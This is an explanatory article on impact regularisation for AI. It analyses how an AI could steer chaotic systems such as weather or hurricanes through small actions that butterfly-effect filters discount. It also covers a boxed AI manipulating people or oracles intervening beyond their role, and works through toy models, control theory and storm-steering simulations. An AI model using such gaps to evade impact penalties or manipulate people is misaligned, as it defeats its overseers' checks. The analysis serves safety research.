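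Suppose the display can change at any of 1,000 moments, all of which count as doing nothing. Each moment leads to different weather a month later, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading to the storm the AI wants. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one way of doing nothing almost certainly produces the storm. But about 990 of the moments don't produce it, and an AI that can't tell which ones do will get its storm only 1% of the time.

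The other commenter answered that the penalty compares the AI's own forecasts, which would barely change with how its electrons moved. This is a good answer for a movement picked at random, but Yudkowsky was talking about one that the AI picks for its results. If the AI's forecasts are the same for two movements, it can't steer by choosing between them. If the forecasts differ, the penalty has to compare the two movements with each other, and designers who have classed both as "doing nothing" have left that comparison out.

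The commenter also described a switch, controlled by a quantum measurement, that either lets the AI's actions through or blocks them. The penalty is the difference between the two cases. But if the AI's circuits run in both cases, radiation that leaks from them bypasses the switch and can affect the weather in both, so the comparison cancels that effect out. The proposal therefore also relies on good insulation, and allows for a chaotic process between the box and the outside world to make leaks harder to exploit.

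Later in the exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a single predictable butterfly effect would defeat the hope that ignorance always hides such effects from the AI. In one of his examples, an oracle foresees that its answer will lead a researcher to break up with a partner, and then goes to enormous lengths to reunite the couple. This oracle is trying to cancel an effect, not exploit one, but the example shows that an AI need not understand air currents to predict a butterfly effect. It might instead know a person well enough to predict what a small remark will lead to.

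### Cooling a data centre

Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) bases two tests on Arbital's weather examples. In both, an AI has to cool a data centre on Earth, where nearly anything it does will change the weather. Filan asks which option a proposed method would lead the AI to choose.

In "Chaotic Weather", the AI can do nothing, cool the data centre normally or start a new ice age. Filan wants the AI to cool the data centre normally, but the ice age cools it more efficiently and changes the positions and momenta of the air molecules by the same amount as normal cooling. One solution is to coarse-grain, for example by measuring the average momentum of the molecules in each region. Another is to describe the world with the same features that people use, if that is possible.

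"Chaotic Hurricanes" is a harder case. The AI can again do nothing or cool the data centre normally. Normal cooling sets off some hurricanes that hit uninhabited land of little economic value and prevents others. The AI can also engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes, which destroys their ability to emit greenhouse gases and so makes the data centre easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes is about the same under all three options, so a measure based on that total would score them about equally. Filan again wants the AI to choose normal cooling.

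A simplified version with numbers shows why counting changed landing places doesn't distinguish steering from disturbance. Suppose ten hurricanes come ashore each year, and each is equally likely to hit any of 50 stretches of coast, five of which are industrial. Normal cooling randomizes where they land, so each has a 1 in 50 chance of landing where it would have landed anyway, and on average 9.8 of the ten land somewhere else. If the AI instead aims all ten at the industrial coast, the average is still 9.8, because each hurricane has the same 1 in 50 chance of landing where it would have landed anyway. But the expected number of hurricanes hitting the industrial coast is one without the AI, one with normal cooling, and ten if the AI aims them.

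This last comparison separates steering from disturbance only for a forecaster who knows that the AI is aiming. Suppose a forecaster sees how the AI set the cooling fans on one day but can't trace their effect on the atmosphere. This forecaster expects one hurricane on the industrial coast whether the AI chose the setting to cool the data centre or to influence hurricanes.

On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Filan discussed the problem with Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist who has developed measures of side effects. Filan said that a butterfly's effect on next year's weather probably shouldn't count as a side effect, while deliberately causing a hurricane over an important city should, and asked whether the difference is only that people care about one of them. Krakovna doubted that any measure could be useful without some information about human values. She mentioned,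 with some reservations, one of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters may depend on whether the bucket held ordinary water or a special kind that people wanted to keep. Krakovna suggested building human preferences into a measure's variables or the weights it gives them.

The difference between steering and disturbance doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. An AI that sends a hurricane to an empty patch of ocean is steering just as much as one that sends it to a city. A test for steering would catch both, and people would then have to use their values to decide which to forbid. A test for damage alone would wrongly count a hurricane that hit the city by accident as steering.

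### A one-bit model

A small model makes the difference exact. The agent chooses a bit a, which is either 0 or 1. A second bit e is the result of a fair coin toss that has already taken place, and it stands for everything else that affects the weather. The outcome is

Y = a XOR e.

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Let Y = 1 mean that a hurricane hits the city.

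Changing a always changes Y, whatever e is. In that sense the hurricane depends completely on the agent. But someone who doesn't know e will make the same forecast for either choice:

P(Y = 1 | a = 0) = P(e = 1) = 1/2

P(Y = 1 | a = 1) = P(e = 0) = 1/2

A filter that compares these two forecasts finds no difference, so it discounts the agent's effect.

Now suppose the agent wants the hurricane to hit the city and has seen the coin. If e is 0 it chooses 1, and if e is 1 it chooses 0. The two bits always differ, so the hurricane always hits the city. An agent that hasn't seen the coin may still be able to guess it. If its guess is right with probability q, it can choose the opposite of whatever it guesses. Y is then 1 exactly when the guess is right, which means that

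P(Y = 1) = q.

An agent with q = 1/2 does no better than a butterfly, while one with q = 0.6 raises the chance of a hurricane from 50% to 60%. If q is below 1/2, the agent can reverse its guesses and get the outcome it wants with probability 1 − q. If nothing in the present determined the coin's result, or if the agent had no access to the facts that determined it, q would stay at 1/2 however intelligent the agent was. In real weather many coins matter at once, and guessing their combined effect is much harder than guessing one.

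The agent's record of choices might not reveal the steering. Suppose it guesses 0 and 1 equally often and is right equally often in both cases. Its bits then look like coin tosses, and they aren't correlated with the outcome, because the hurricane hits with probability q after either bit. The signs of steering are that the hurricane hits more than half the time and that the agent's bits are correlated with the coin. An investigator who replaced the agent's choices with random ones, as in a clinical trial, would remove both signs and conclude that the choice of bit has no effect on the odds.

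The table compares a butterfly, whose bit is independent of the coin, with an agent that knows the coin's value and wants Y to be 1. Each number is the size of the change in the probability that Y = 1.

| Test | Butterfly | Agent that knows e |
|---|---|---|
| Would the other bit have changed Y? | Always | Always |
| Bit 1 compared with bit 0, by a forecaster who doesn't know e | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 1 compared with bit 0, by a forecaster who knows e | 1 | 1 |
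| Whole policy compared with always choosing 0, by a forecaster who doesn't know e | 0 | 1/2 |

A filter that evaluates one bit at a time can't distinguish the agent from the butterfly, even with a better-informed forecaster. A forecaster who doesn't know the coin excuses both, and one who does counts both. The filter can distinguish them only by comparing whole policies, because the agent's policy includes the rule by which it fits its bit to the coin. For that comparison, the forecaster has to know the rule, or at least what the agent can find out and what it wants.

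### Dependence without a change in the odds

The agent's bit is related to the hurricane in the same way that Park finds a butterfly's flap is related to a tornado. An outcome *depends on* an act if it would have been different without the act. An act *raises the probability* of an outcome if the outcome is more likely with the act than without it. Usually both are true, but either can be true without the other. A rooster's crow is a good sign that the sun is about to rise, though silencing the rooster wouldn't delay the sunrise. The tornado, in contrast, depends on the flap, but the flap doesn't raise its probability.

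Even specialists can confuse steering with disturbance. Park criticises the philosopher Barry Loewer for writing that a butterfly's flap can change the *probability* of a distant storm. Lorenz had already noted in his 1972 lecture that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

Equal odds can also mean that an act makes no difference. Park imagines John sneezing in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The tornado is equally likely with or without the sneeze, because no way of sneezing could stop it in time. A butterfly's flap weeks earlier also leaves the odds equal, but only because the flaps that lead to a tornado are very finely mixed with those that don't. Park calls this "counterfactual hypersensitivity".

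In the one-bit model, the sneeze corresponds to Y = e, where the agent's bit has no effect on the outcome. The odds are 50:50 for either bit, as they are when Y = a XOR e. A filter that checks only the odds for each action therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though an agent that has seen the coin can fully control the outcome when Y = a XOR e.

The odds also depend on how precisely we describe the act. They are equal if we say only that "the butterfly flaps". But if the laws of physics are deterministic and we specify the exact movement of the wings and the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere, the tornado's probability is either 1 or 0. An agent that steers chooses among exact movements, or at least among ranges of movement narrow enough to favour one outcome.

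However, it is a mistake to compare an exact description of what happened with a broad description of the alternative. Park gives the example of someone who rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the safer bus, and arrives unharmed. Given every detail of that ride, a safe arrival was certain, while taking the bus in general carries a small risk. This comparison implies that riding the motorcycle made a safe arrival more likely, which is absurd. A filter that compared an AI's exact behaviour with a vague baseline would make the same error, and could count the AI as having raised the probability of almost anything that followed.

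Park asks what the concept of causation is for. People look for causes largely because they want what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls "effective strategies", ways of changing the world to get what they want. Making butterflies flap is not an effective strategy for preventing storms, because large-scale changes of that kind only "reshuffle an already shuffled deck". Park writes that to change the odds, people would need godlike control over the present weather and godlike powers of prediction to know what each state of the weather would lead to.

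Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that gives an idea of how much there is to know. In it, two oxygen atoms bounce around in a closed container while the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe pulls on them. By their 56th collision, that pull has noticeably changed where the atoms meet.

This is strong evidence that nobody can choose a wingbeat for its effect on the weather months later, but it is weaker evidence against steering in general. Whether an agent can exploit a connection depends on what it knows and how finely it can act, and Park is mainly concerned with what people can observe and control. Prediction also breaks down much faster in some systems than in others. Park puts the timescale of chaos at about 14 days for the weather but about five seconds for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Dice,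 coins and roulette wheels aren't chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, but they too turn tiny differences into different outcomes within a single throw or spin. To influence one of them, an agent has to predict only a few seconds of motion, and it doesn't have to be right every time.

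## How far small choices can steer a chaotic system

Chaos lets a puff of air move a hurricane, but it also makes it hard to predict which puff would move it where. If no agent could overcome this difficulty, a butterfly-effect filter could safely ignore chaotic effects, because no agent could exploit them. Whether an agent can overcome it depends on how much the agent knows, how far ahead it has to predict, and whether it acts once or can keep correcting its course.

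### Why partial knowledge helps so little

In the 2012 comment thread under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared a hurricane to a million yes-or-no events. If a hurricane depended on a single hidden coin, an agent that could guess the coin with 60% accuracy could raise the chance of a hurricane to 60%. If it depended on many hidden coins, the agent would have to get their combined effect right, and its accuracy would fall very quickly.

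Suppose the outcome is

Y = a XOR e₁ XOR e₂ XOR … XOR e_k,

where a is the agent's own bit and e₁ to e_k are independent hidden bits, each of which the agent guesses with 99% accuracy. Two wrong guesses cancel out. With two hidden bits, the agent therefore predicts their combined effect correctly if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. With k hidden bits it is correct whenever the number of wrong guesses is even:

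P(correct) = 1/2 + (0.98^k)/2.

The 0.98 is the chance of a right guess minus the chance of a wrong one. Each additional hidden bit multiplies the agent's advantage by 0.98, a rule cryptographers call the piling-up lemma. The agent's accuracy is about 91% for 10 hidden bits, 57% for 100 and 50% for 1,000.

To be right 60% of the time, the agent can make only about 0.8 wrong guesses on average across all the bits, however many there are. That requires 99.92% accuracy on each of 1,000 bits, or 99.99992% on each of a million.

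Another commenter objected that the 50% probability only reflects the forecaster's ignorance. Given the exact state of the world, a sneeze either prevents the hurricane or doesn't. Christiano replied that real weather depends on astronomical numbers of independent quantum events. Even in a deterministic world, Yao's XOR lemma from computer science leads to much the same conclusion for an agent with limited computing power. If each bit is somewhat hard to compute, the XOR of many bits is almost impossible to guess better than chance.

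Christiano had also said that learning about one event helps only someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. The commenter replied that some information about every event is enough. That is mathematically right, but as Christiano answered, the remaining advantage shrinks exponentially, and nobody could use an advantage of 2 to the power of minus a billion. Christiano's argument is the stronger one for storms.

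A similar dispute took place under *Does butterfly affect?*, a forum post by a complexity researcher who argues that the effect of one wingbeat will not normally rise above the background noise. A reader replied that "noise" is just a name for small effects that people lack the knowledge or computing power to calculate. The reader added that a sufficiently advanced predictor could take the wingbeat into account, but would also have to track every other wingbeat on Earth.

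Christiano's argument is weaker where the outcome depends on only a few things, as in Yudkowsky's example of the oracle whose answer ends a relationship. XOR is also the least favourable way of combining hidden bits for an agent trying to predict the outcome. Suppose instead that a majority of about 1,000 voters decides the outcome, and each is equally likely to vote either way. An agent that guesses each vote with 99% accuracy will predict the winner about 94% of the time, and this figure hardly changes with more voters. The outcome is therefore much easier to predict than with XOR, but a small push rarely changes it, because one extra vote is decisive only about one time in 40.

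### The prediction horizon

An agent that wants to steer the weather usually has approximate knowledge of its present state, and this knowledge becomes less useful the further ahead the agent looks. Let δ be the agent's initial error and Δ the error at which its forecast becomes useless. If errors grow at the rate λ, the error after time t is δ·e^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

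T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) calls T the horizon of predictability. Because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error, each tenfold reduction in that error adds only the same amount of time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, therefore describes the returns to better measurement as logarithmic.

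A simplified pinball table shows how soon a player can lose control of a chaotic system. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. If the ball hits a bumper slightly off its expected line, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error is at least 2L/R = 5 times as large when it reaches the next bumper. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm within 12 bounces, which is enough to make the ball miss a bumper. An error of a tenth of a millimetre does the same by the fourth bounce. Aiming a million times more precisely gains the player only eight or nine bounces.

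*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasting models, finds that errors double about every 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, starting data a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by about two weeks, the time errors take to double ten times. If errors of every size grew at that rate, an agent with fine enough measurements could forecast months ahead.

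### Why the atmosphere may have a fixed limit

The formula assumes a single growth rate, but in turbulent air small eddies change much faster than large ones. De Jesus Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain how this can limit the horizon. An error in eddies of one size spreads to larger eddies in roughly the time the smaller ones take to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large turns over in about 63% of the time. If the largest eddies take T₀ to turn over, then an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies reaches the largest ones within about

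T₀ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7 T₀.

An agent that tracks eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size gets more than 99% of the available time, so tracking smaller ones gains it almost nothing. Lorenz anticipated this result in 1969, writing that the time available in such a system "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

Below the size of the smallest eddies, errors do grow exponentially and the original formula applies again, but this is of no practical use. With a wind of 10 metres per second and turbulence a kilometre across, the largest eddies turn over in about 100 seconds and the smallest in about 3 milliseconds. To see another 100 seconds ahead, a forecaster would have to divide the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the error was that small, the random thermal motion of the air, which nobody can control, would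 matter more.

Thermal noise may also mask the effect of a real butterfly. In a simplified model of turbulence, de Jesus Valadão and colleagues find that viscosity first shrinks a disturbance below the scale of the smallest eddies, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The disturbance later grows again, so a literal butterfly effect is possible, but by then the disturbance may be indistinguishable from thermal noise.

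The limit for the whole atmosphere is less clear. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* derives a limit of about 14 days if small eddies carry as much energy as in the standard theory, and no fixed limit if they carry much less. According to *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025), rising moist air is crucial to the rapid growth of small errors, and today's forecasts have not yet reached the limit.

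Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week figure. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather that actually followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days.

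However, this method requires knowing the later weather, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting data in real time. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's flaws, since the same starting data reduced another model's error by at most 21%. The version of GraphCast they used works on a grid of about 100 km, which leaves out the small eddies that are supposed to impose the limit.

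A model can also forecast the weather well but be a poor guide to the effects of a small push. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of very small errors found in physics-based models. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it runs in 24-hour steps, but tiny errors grow slowly in this mode. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grow much more like they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts are useful for only two days. An agent that relied on the 24-hour version could predict next week's weather fairly well and still misjudge how a puff of air would change it.

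### Choosing among many perturbations

An agent may have thousands of small actions to choose from, like the AI whose display could change at any of 1,000 moments. Call each of these a *perturbation*, meaning a small change to the system that the filter does not count. If each of N perturbations again has an independent 1% chance of leading to the outcome the agent wants, an agent with perfect foresight succeeds with probability

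1 − 0.99^N.

This is 63% for 100 perturbations and 99% for about 460. An agent with no foresight stays at 1%.

Real agents would be somewhere in between. Score the outcomes on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better for the agent, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let ρ be the correlation between the agent's forecasts and the outcomes. Each outcome can then be written as

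outcome = ρ · F + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where F is the forecast, on the same scale, and Z is everything the agent can't foresee. If the agent picks the perturbation with the highest F, it selects for F but not for Z, which still averages zero. Its expected gain is therefore ρ times the expected largest of N random draws from the bell curve. That largest draw averages about 2.5 for 100 perturbations, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

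The table gives the agent's chance of an outcome in the best 1% of the scale.

| Perturbations to choose from | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.9% | 11% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.6% | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3.2% | 55% | nearly 100% |

Better forecasts help much more than extra perturbations. Going from 100 perturbations to a million doesn't quite double the expected gain, while doubling ρ doubles it exactly. If ρ is zero, the agent gains nothing from any number of perturbations. But a weak forecast can still be dangerous if the agent can use it often, as in the example of the 10,000 evenly balanced contests.

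The forecast has to correlate with the *differences* the perturbations make. Knowing that next month will be wet doesn't help an agent choose between two puffs of air if the month will be equally wet after either.

This sets a rough limit on what one push can do. Suppose the agent knows the state of the system to within δ and can push it by p. Both the error and the effect of the push grow at the rate λ. The push takes a time of (1/λ) · ln(Δ/p) to make a large difference, Δ, and the agent's forecast lasts for (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ). The push takes effect before the forecast fails only if p is at least as large as δ, so an agent that acts once can't reliably steer with pushes much smaller than its uncertainty about the system. For example, an agent could reliably steer a storm with a wingbeat only if it knew the surrounding atmosphere to within about the size of the disturbance the wingbeat makes.

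### Feedback needs only short-range prediction

An agent that can measure the result of each push and correct it only has to predict as far ahead as its next correction, whereas an agent that acts once has to get its only push right in advance.

Take a quantity x that doubles at every step unless the agent adds a correction u:

x_next = 2x + u.

If the agent does nothing, a deviation of 0.001 grows to more than 1,000 in 20 steps. Suppose instead that the agent measures x at each step with an error of at most 0.001, and sets u to minus twice the measured value. This cancels everything except twice the measurement error, so x stays within 0.002 of zero from then on, and later corrections never exceed 0.006 in size. With the same measurement error, the agent could predict the uncorrected system for only about ten steps before its prediction was off by 1, but it can control the system indefinitely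 by correcting it at each step.

Chaos can even reduce the energy needed for this kind of control. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, explains that engineers can exploit the many unstable repeating motions inside a chaotic system. If the system were exactly on one of these motions and nothing disturbed it, it would repeat that motion forever. Small corrections can keep the system close to one with little energy.

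The corrections still have to be large enough to overcome unforeseen disturbances. If disturbances can increase the deviation by as much as W at each step, and the agent can reduce it by at most U, then in the worst case a deviation x becomes 2x − U + W. If U is smaller than W, this is larger than x, so the worst-case deviation keeps growing whatever the agent does. A filter that exempted only pushes smaller than the system's ordinary noise would therefore prevent full control of such a system, though the agent might still make some outcomes more likely.

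An agent that steers by feedback also has to keep observing and correcting the system. If it loses contact, chaos soon carries the system away from where the agent was holding it. Other controllers, such as people who notice what is happening, may respond faster and undo its corrections.

### How much information the agent needs

To steer an unstable system in this way, a controller must receive information about it at least as fast as the instability creates new uncertainty. Control theorists call this result the *data-rate theorem*.

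*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) describes the simplest case, a quantity that grows by a factor A at every step. To keep the quantity within bounds, a controller must receive more than log₂ A bits per step. If the quantity doubles, one bit can specify which half of the possible range it is in. This halves the uncertainty, but the next doubling restores it, so one bit per step only keeps the uncertainty from growing. If errors grow fivefold, as on the pinball table, the controller needs more than 2.3 bits per step.

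A system may be unstable in several directions at once. In a linear system, the required rate R is then the sum over all the directions that grow:

R > Σ log₂ |Aᵢ|, for every i with |Aᵢ| > 1.

Each Aᵢ is the factor by which deviations grow in one direction. Directions in which deviations shrink add nothing.

The classical theorem assumes that a sensor measures the system perfectly and sends the result through a limited channel. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the theorem's minimum also applies to the information in the sensor's own measurements, even if the sensor is noisy or distorts what it measures. If the sensors provide too little information, no controller can make up for it, however intelligent it is. The paper also finds that the controller may need more than the minimum when its remaining uncertainty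 doesn't follow a bell curve.

Weather is nonlinear, and *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that the growth rates of a nonlinear system do not automatically give its minimum data rate. Kawan's result helps explain why: to keep a chaotic system within some region, the controller needs information only about the instability that would push it out. In Kawan's lower bound, that instability is the total minus the part that only moves the system around inside the region. If the system already settles into chaotic motion inside the region, the controller needs no information to keep it there. Similarly, January weather stays typical of January without intervention, but holding a storm on a chosen track would require a constant supply of observations.

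The amount of information the agent needs therefore depends on how precisely it wants to fix the outcome. The cubic kilometre of turbulent air described earlier contains more than 10²⁰ of the smallest eddies, each of which turns over about 300 times a second. At one bit per turnover, controlling all of them would take more than 10²² bits a second. An agent that only wants to move a storm can instead treat the eddies as noise and correct their combined effect on the storm, if its pushes are strong enough.

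### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos to argue against some stories about very powerful AI. In one, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of story ridiculous because chaos would make some event in the chain unpredictable to any intelligence.

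AI Impacts also argues that some skills have a low ceiling. Humans already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, though computers have become much better at chess than the best human players. In pinball, AI Impacts says, no intelligence can plan its next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. If many important tasks are like pinball, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over people than one might expect.

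The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the pinball example refutes the argument it is meant to support, because professionals can play for days without losing a ball. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it predictably, so they seldom have to predict a long series of bounces. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches. Other critics pointed out that fast controllers manage fusion plasma, which is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone. They also argued that speed, foresight and strength can partly replace one another, so a fast agent can manage with poorer predictions and weaker pushes.

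AI Impacts concedes that an AI could outplay humans at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. It also grants that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

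The critics are right that an agent can control a system without being able to predict it far ahead. But AI Impacts is right about the boxed AI, which makes one remark and then has to rely on a long chain of events it can neither watch nor correct. An agent trying to steer next year's weather with one puff of air today would be in the same position.

AI Impacts extends its argument to the human brain. It reports that chaos in neurons typically amplifies small differences in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore couldn't test thousands of remarks on such a copy and pick the one with exactly the right effect, and AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than many assume. But it accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain aren't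 chaotic or because the chaos has stable statistics. An AI can also see how a person responds to each remark before it chooses the next one, so it only needs to do somewhat better than chance at each reply rather than predict the whole conversation in advance.

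## Experiments on steering with small changes

Researchers have steered chaotic systems in the laboratory and, later, storms in computer simulations, but nobody has shown that they can steer a real storm. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described how to hold a chaotic system near one of its unstable repeating motions. The controller waits until the system comes close to that motion, then on each pass slightly adjusts a setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field, to bring the system back toward it.

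In the same year, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano tried the method on a thin metal ribbon that bent chaotically in an oscillating magnetic field. By making small changes to the field, they held the ribbon in a regular motion and could switch it at will between two such motions. They had no equations for the ribbon and worked out the corrections from measurements of its earlier motion.

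### Keeping Lorenz's model on one wing

The atmosphere is much harder to measure than a ribbon, so later experiments have tested whether a controller can work with poor information. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used the three-variable model of convection that Lorenz published in 1963. A plot of its motion looks like a pair of butterfly wings. The system circles one wing and crosses to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it on one wing.

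One run of the model stands in for nature. The controller never sees this run directly and receives only a noisy measurement every eight time steps, while one trip around a wing takes about 75 steps. After each measurement, the controller does the following:

1. It combines the measurement with its earlier forecasts to get three equally likely estimates of the present state.
2. It runs all three forward, in the most successful settings for about four trips around a wing.
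3. If none of the forecasts changes wings, it does nothing until the next measurement.
4. If at least one does, it compares that forecast with one that stays. The difference between them gives the direction of a small push, which it applies to nature at each of the next seven steps.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of each setting, each lasting 8,000 steps. They counted a trial as a success only if the system stayed on one wing throughout. *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, in Physics World, gives a success rate of at least 80% when the forecasts extended far enough ahead. With forecasts shorter than two and a half trips, the controller rarely succeeded. Pushes in random directions didn't work either.

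Pushes slightly larger than 0.04, in the units of the model's variables, were enough to steer the system. That is about 3% of the typical measurement error and an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the state. A single push that small shouldn't be able to steer reliably, but the controller pushes repeatedly. Seven pushes of 0.05 add up to as much as 0.35, slightly more than the estimation error of 0.32. Miyoshi and Sun also found that many pushes did not prevent the next change of wings by themselves, but leaving them out sharply reduced the success rate. A filter that ignored any push smaller than the measurement error would ignore every push in the experiment, although together they determine which wing the system stays on.

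In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger model, relying on noisy and incomplete measurements.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) moved from toy models to a simulated tropical cyclone on a grid with 5 km spacing. The controller also had to estimate the storm's state from imperfect measurements. Every hour for three days, it ran 100 one-hour forecasts and used them to decide where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air.

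Sawada and colleagues aimed to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals (hPa), since a higher central pressure means a weaker storm. They tried six settings, from changing nearly every grid point around the storm to changing only the few most promising ones. The storm weakened in all but the most restrictive setting. The best places to act were about 250 km from the centre, where drier air reduced the convection that powers the storm. An earlier study of ocean cooling had concluded that weakening a hurricane would require treating around 100,000 square kilometres. The new controller could do it by treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, because it kept moving the treated area.

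The treatment was still strong, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. Sawada and colleagues didn't measure how often the method succeeds, and don't claim that anyone could use it on a real cyclone. The controller also made its forecasts with the same model that simulated the storm, an advantage no real forecaster has.

### Turning Fiona into Sandy

The controller in these experiments could correct its course, but Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, changed the weather only once, at the start of a forecast, and then let the simulation run. They wanted to create a gray swan, an extreme event that could plausibly happen but hasn't yet. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia. Their template was Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the East Coast of the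 United States, a turn that no other hurricane on record has made.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that calculates large air movements from physical equations and leaves smaller processes to a neural network. The model is *differentiable*, which means that a computer can work backwards from a forecast and calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the result. These sensitivities together form the *gradient*. Hakim and Agrawal then used gradient descent, the method by which engineers train neural networks, to adjust the starting state until the forecast had a deep storm where they wanted one. The search tries to make the following score as small as possible:

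J = (h − g)² + α·C + β·N

- h measures how deep the storm is at a chosen point near Sandy's landfall, 48 hours after the start. Lower values mean a deeper storm.
- g is the target for h, which they set extremely low.
- C is the average squared change to the starting temperatures, so the search favours small changes.
- N is the average squared jump in the first hour of the forecast, which discourages noisy starting states.
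- α and β are the weights of the two penalties.

The search ran for 1,000 rounds. In each, the computer made a forecast, calculated the gradient and slightly adjusted the starting state. The forecast storm shifted from Nova Scotia to the target during roughly the first 200 rounds, then grew stronger in the remaining rounds.

In the final forecast, Fiona follows nearly its original course for 36 hours and then turns sharply toward the coast. Its central pressure falls to 919 hPa. In the control forecast, which starts from the unaltered weather, the pressure is 976 hPa and the storm is near Nova Scotia. Sandy reached 940 hPa.

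Most of the steering came from changes made away from the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes in a box around the storm, it moved north more slowly but didn't turn west. When they kept only the changes outside the box, they got a 954 hPa storm much like the one in the full solution. These changes slightly weakened and shifted a trough (a southward dip in the jet stream), so the hurricane later merged with it.

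When the penalty on the size of the changes was five times as heavy, the storm reached only about 940 hPa, and when it was ten times as heavy, 950 hPa. Starting 24 hours before the target time worked about as well as starting 48 hours before. Twelve hours was too little time to move Fiona, and the search created a second storm at the coast instead.

The same settings worked on four other hurricanes, though the chosen forecasts ran for up to four days.

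| Hurricane | Length of forecast | Final pressure in the control | Final pressure after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

### Searched changes and random changes

For comparison, Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 forecasts of Fiona from randomly altered starting temperatures, with changes of about the same average size as those the search had found. None of the resulting storms came close to the searched one in position or strength. Most of the variation was in how far the storm had moved along its usual track. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the random changes affected only temperature, while the search could alter winds as well.)

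The random changes correspond to the butterfly, and the searched change corresponds to an agent that steers. None of the 1,000 random changes produced a Sandy-like storm, so we can be about 95% confident that changes of this kind produce one less than 0.3% of the time. A forecaster who knew only the size of the searched change would therefore expect Fiona to stay offshore, but one who knew the exact change and had the model would expect it to hit the coast. A butterfly-effect filter based on what changes of that size usually do will discount the searched change along with the random ones.

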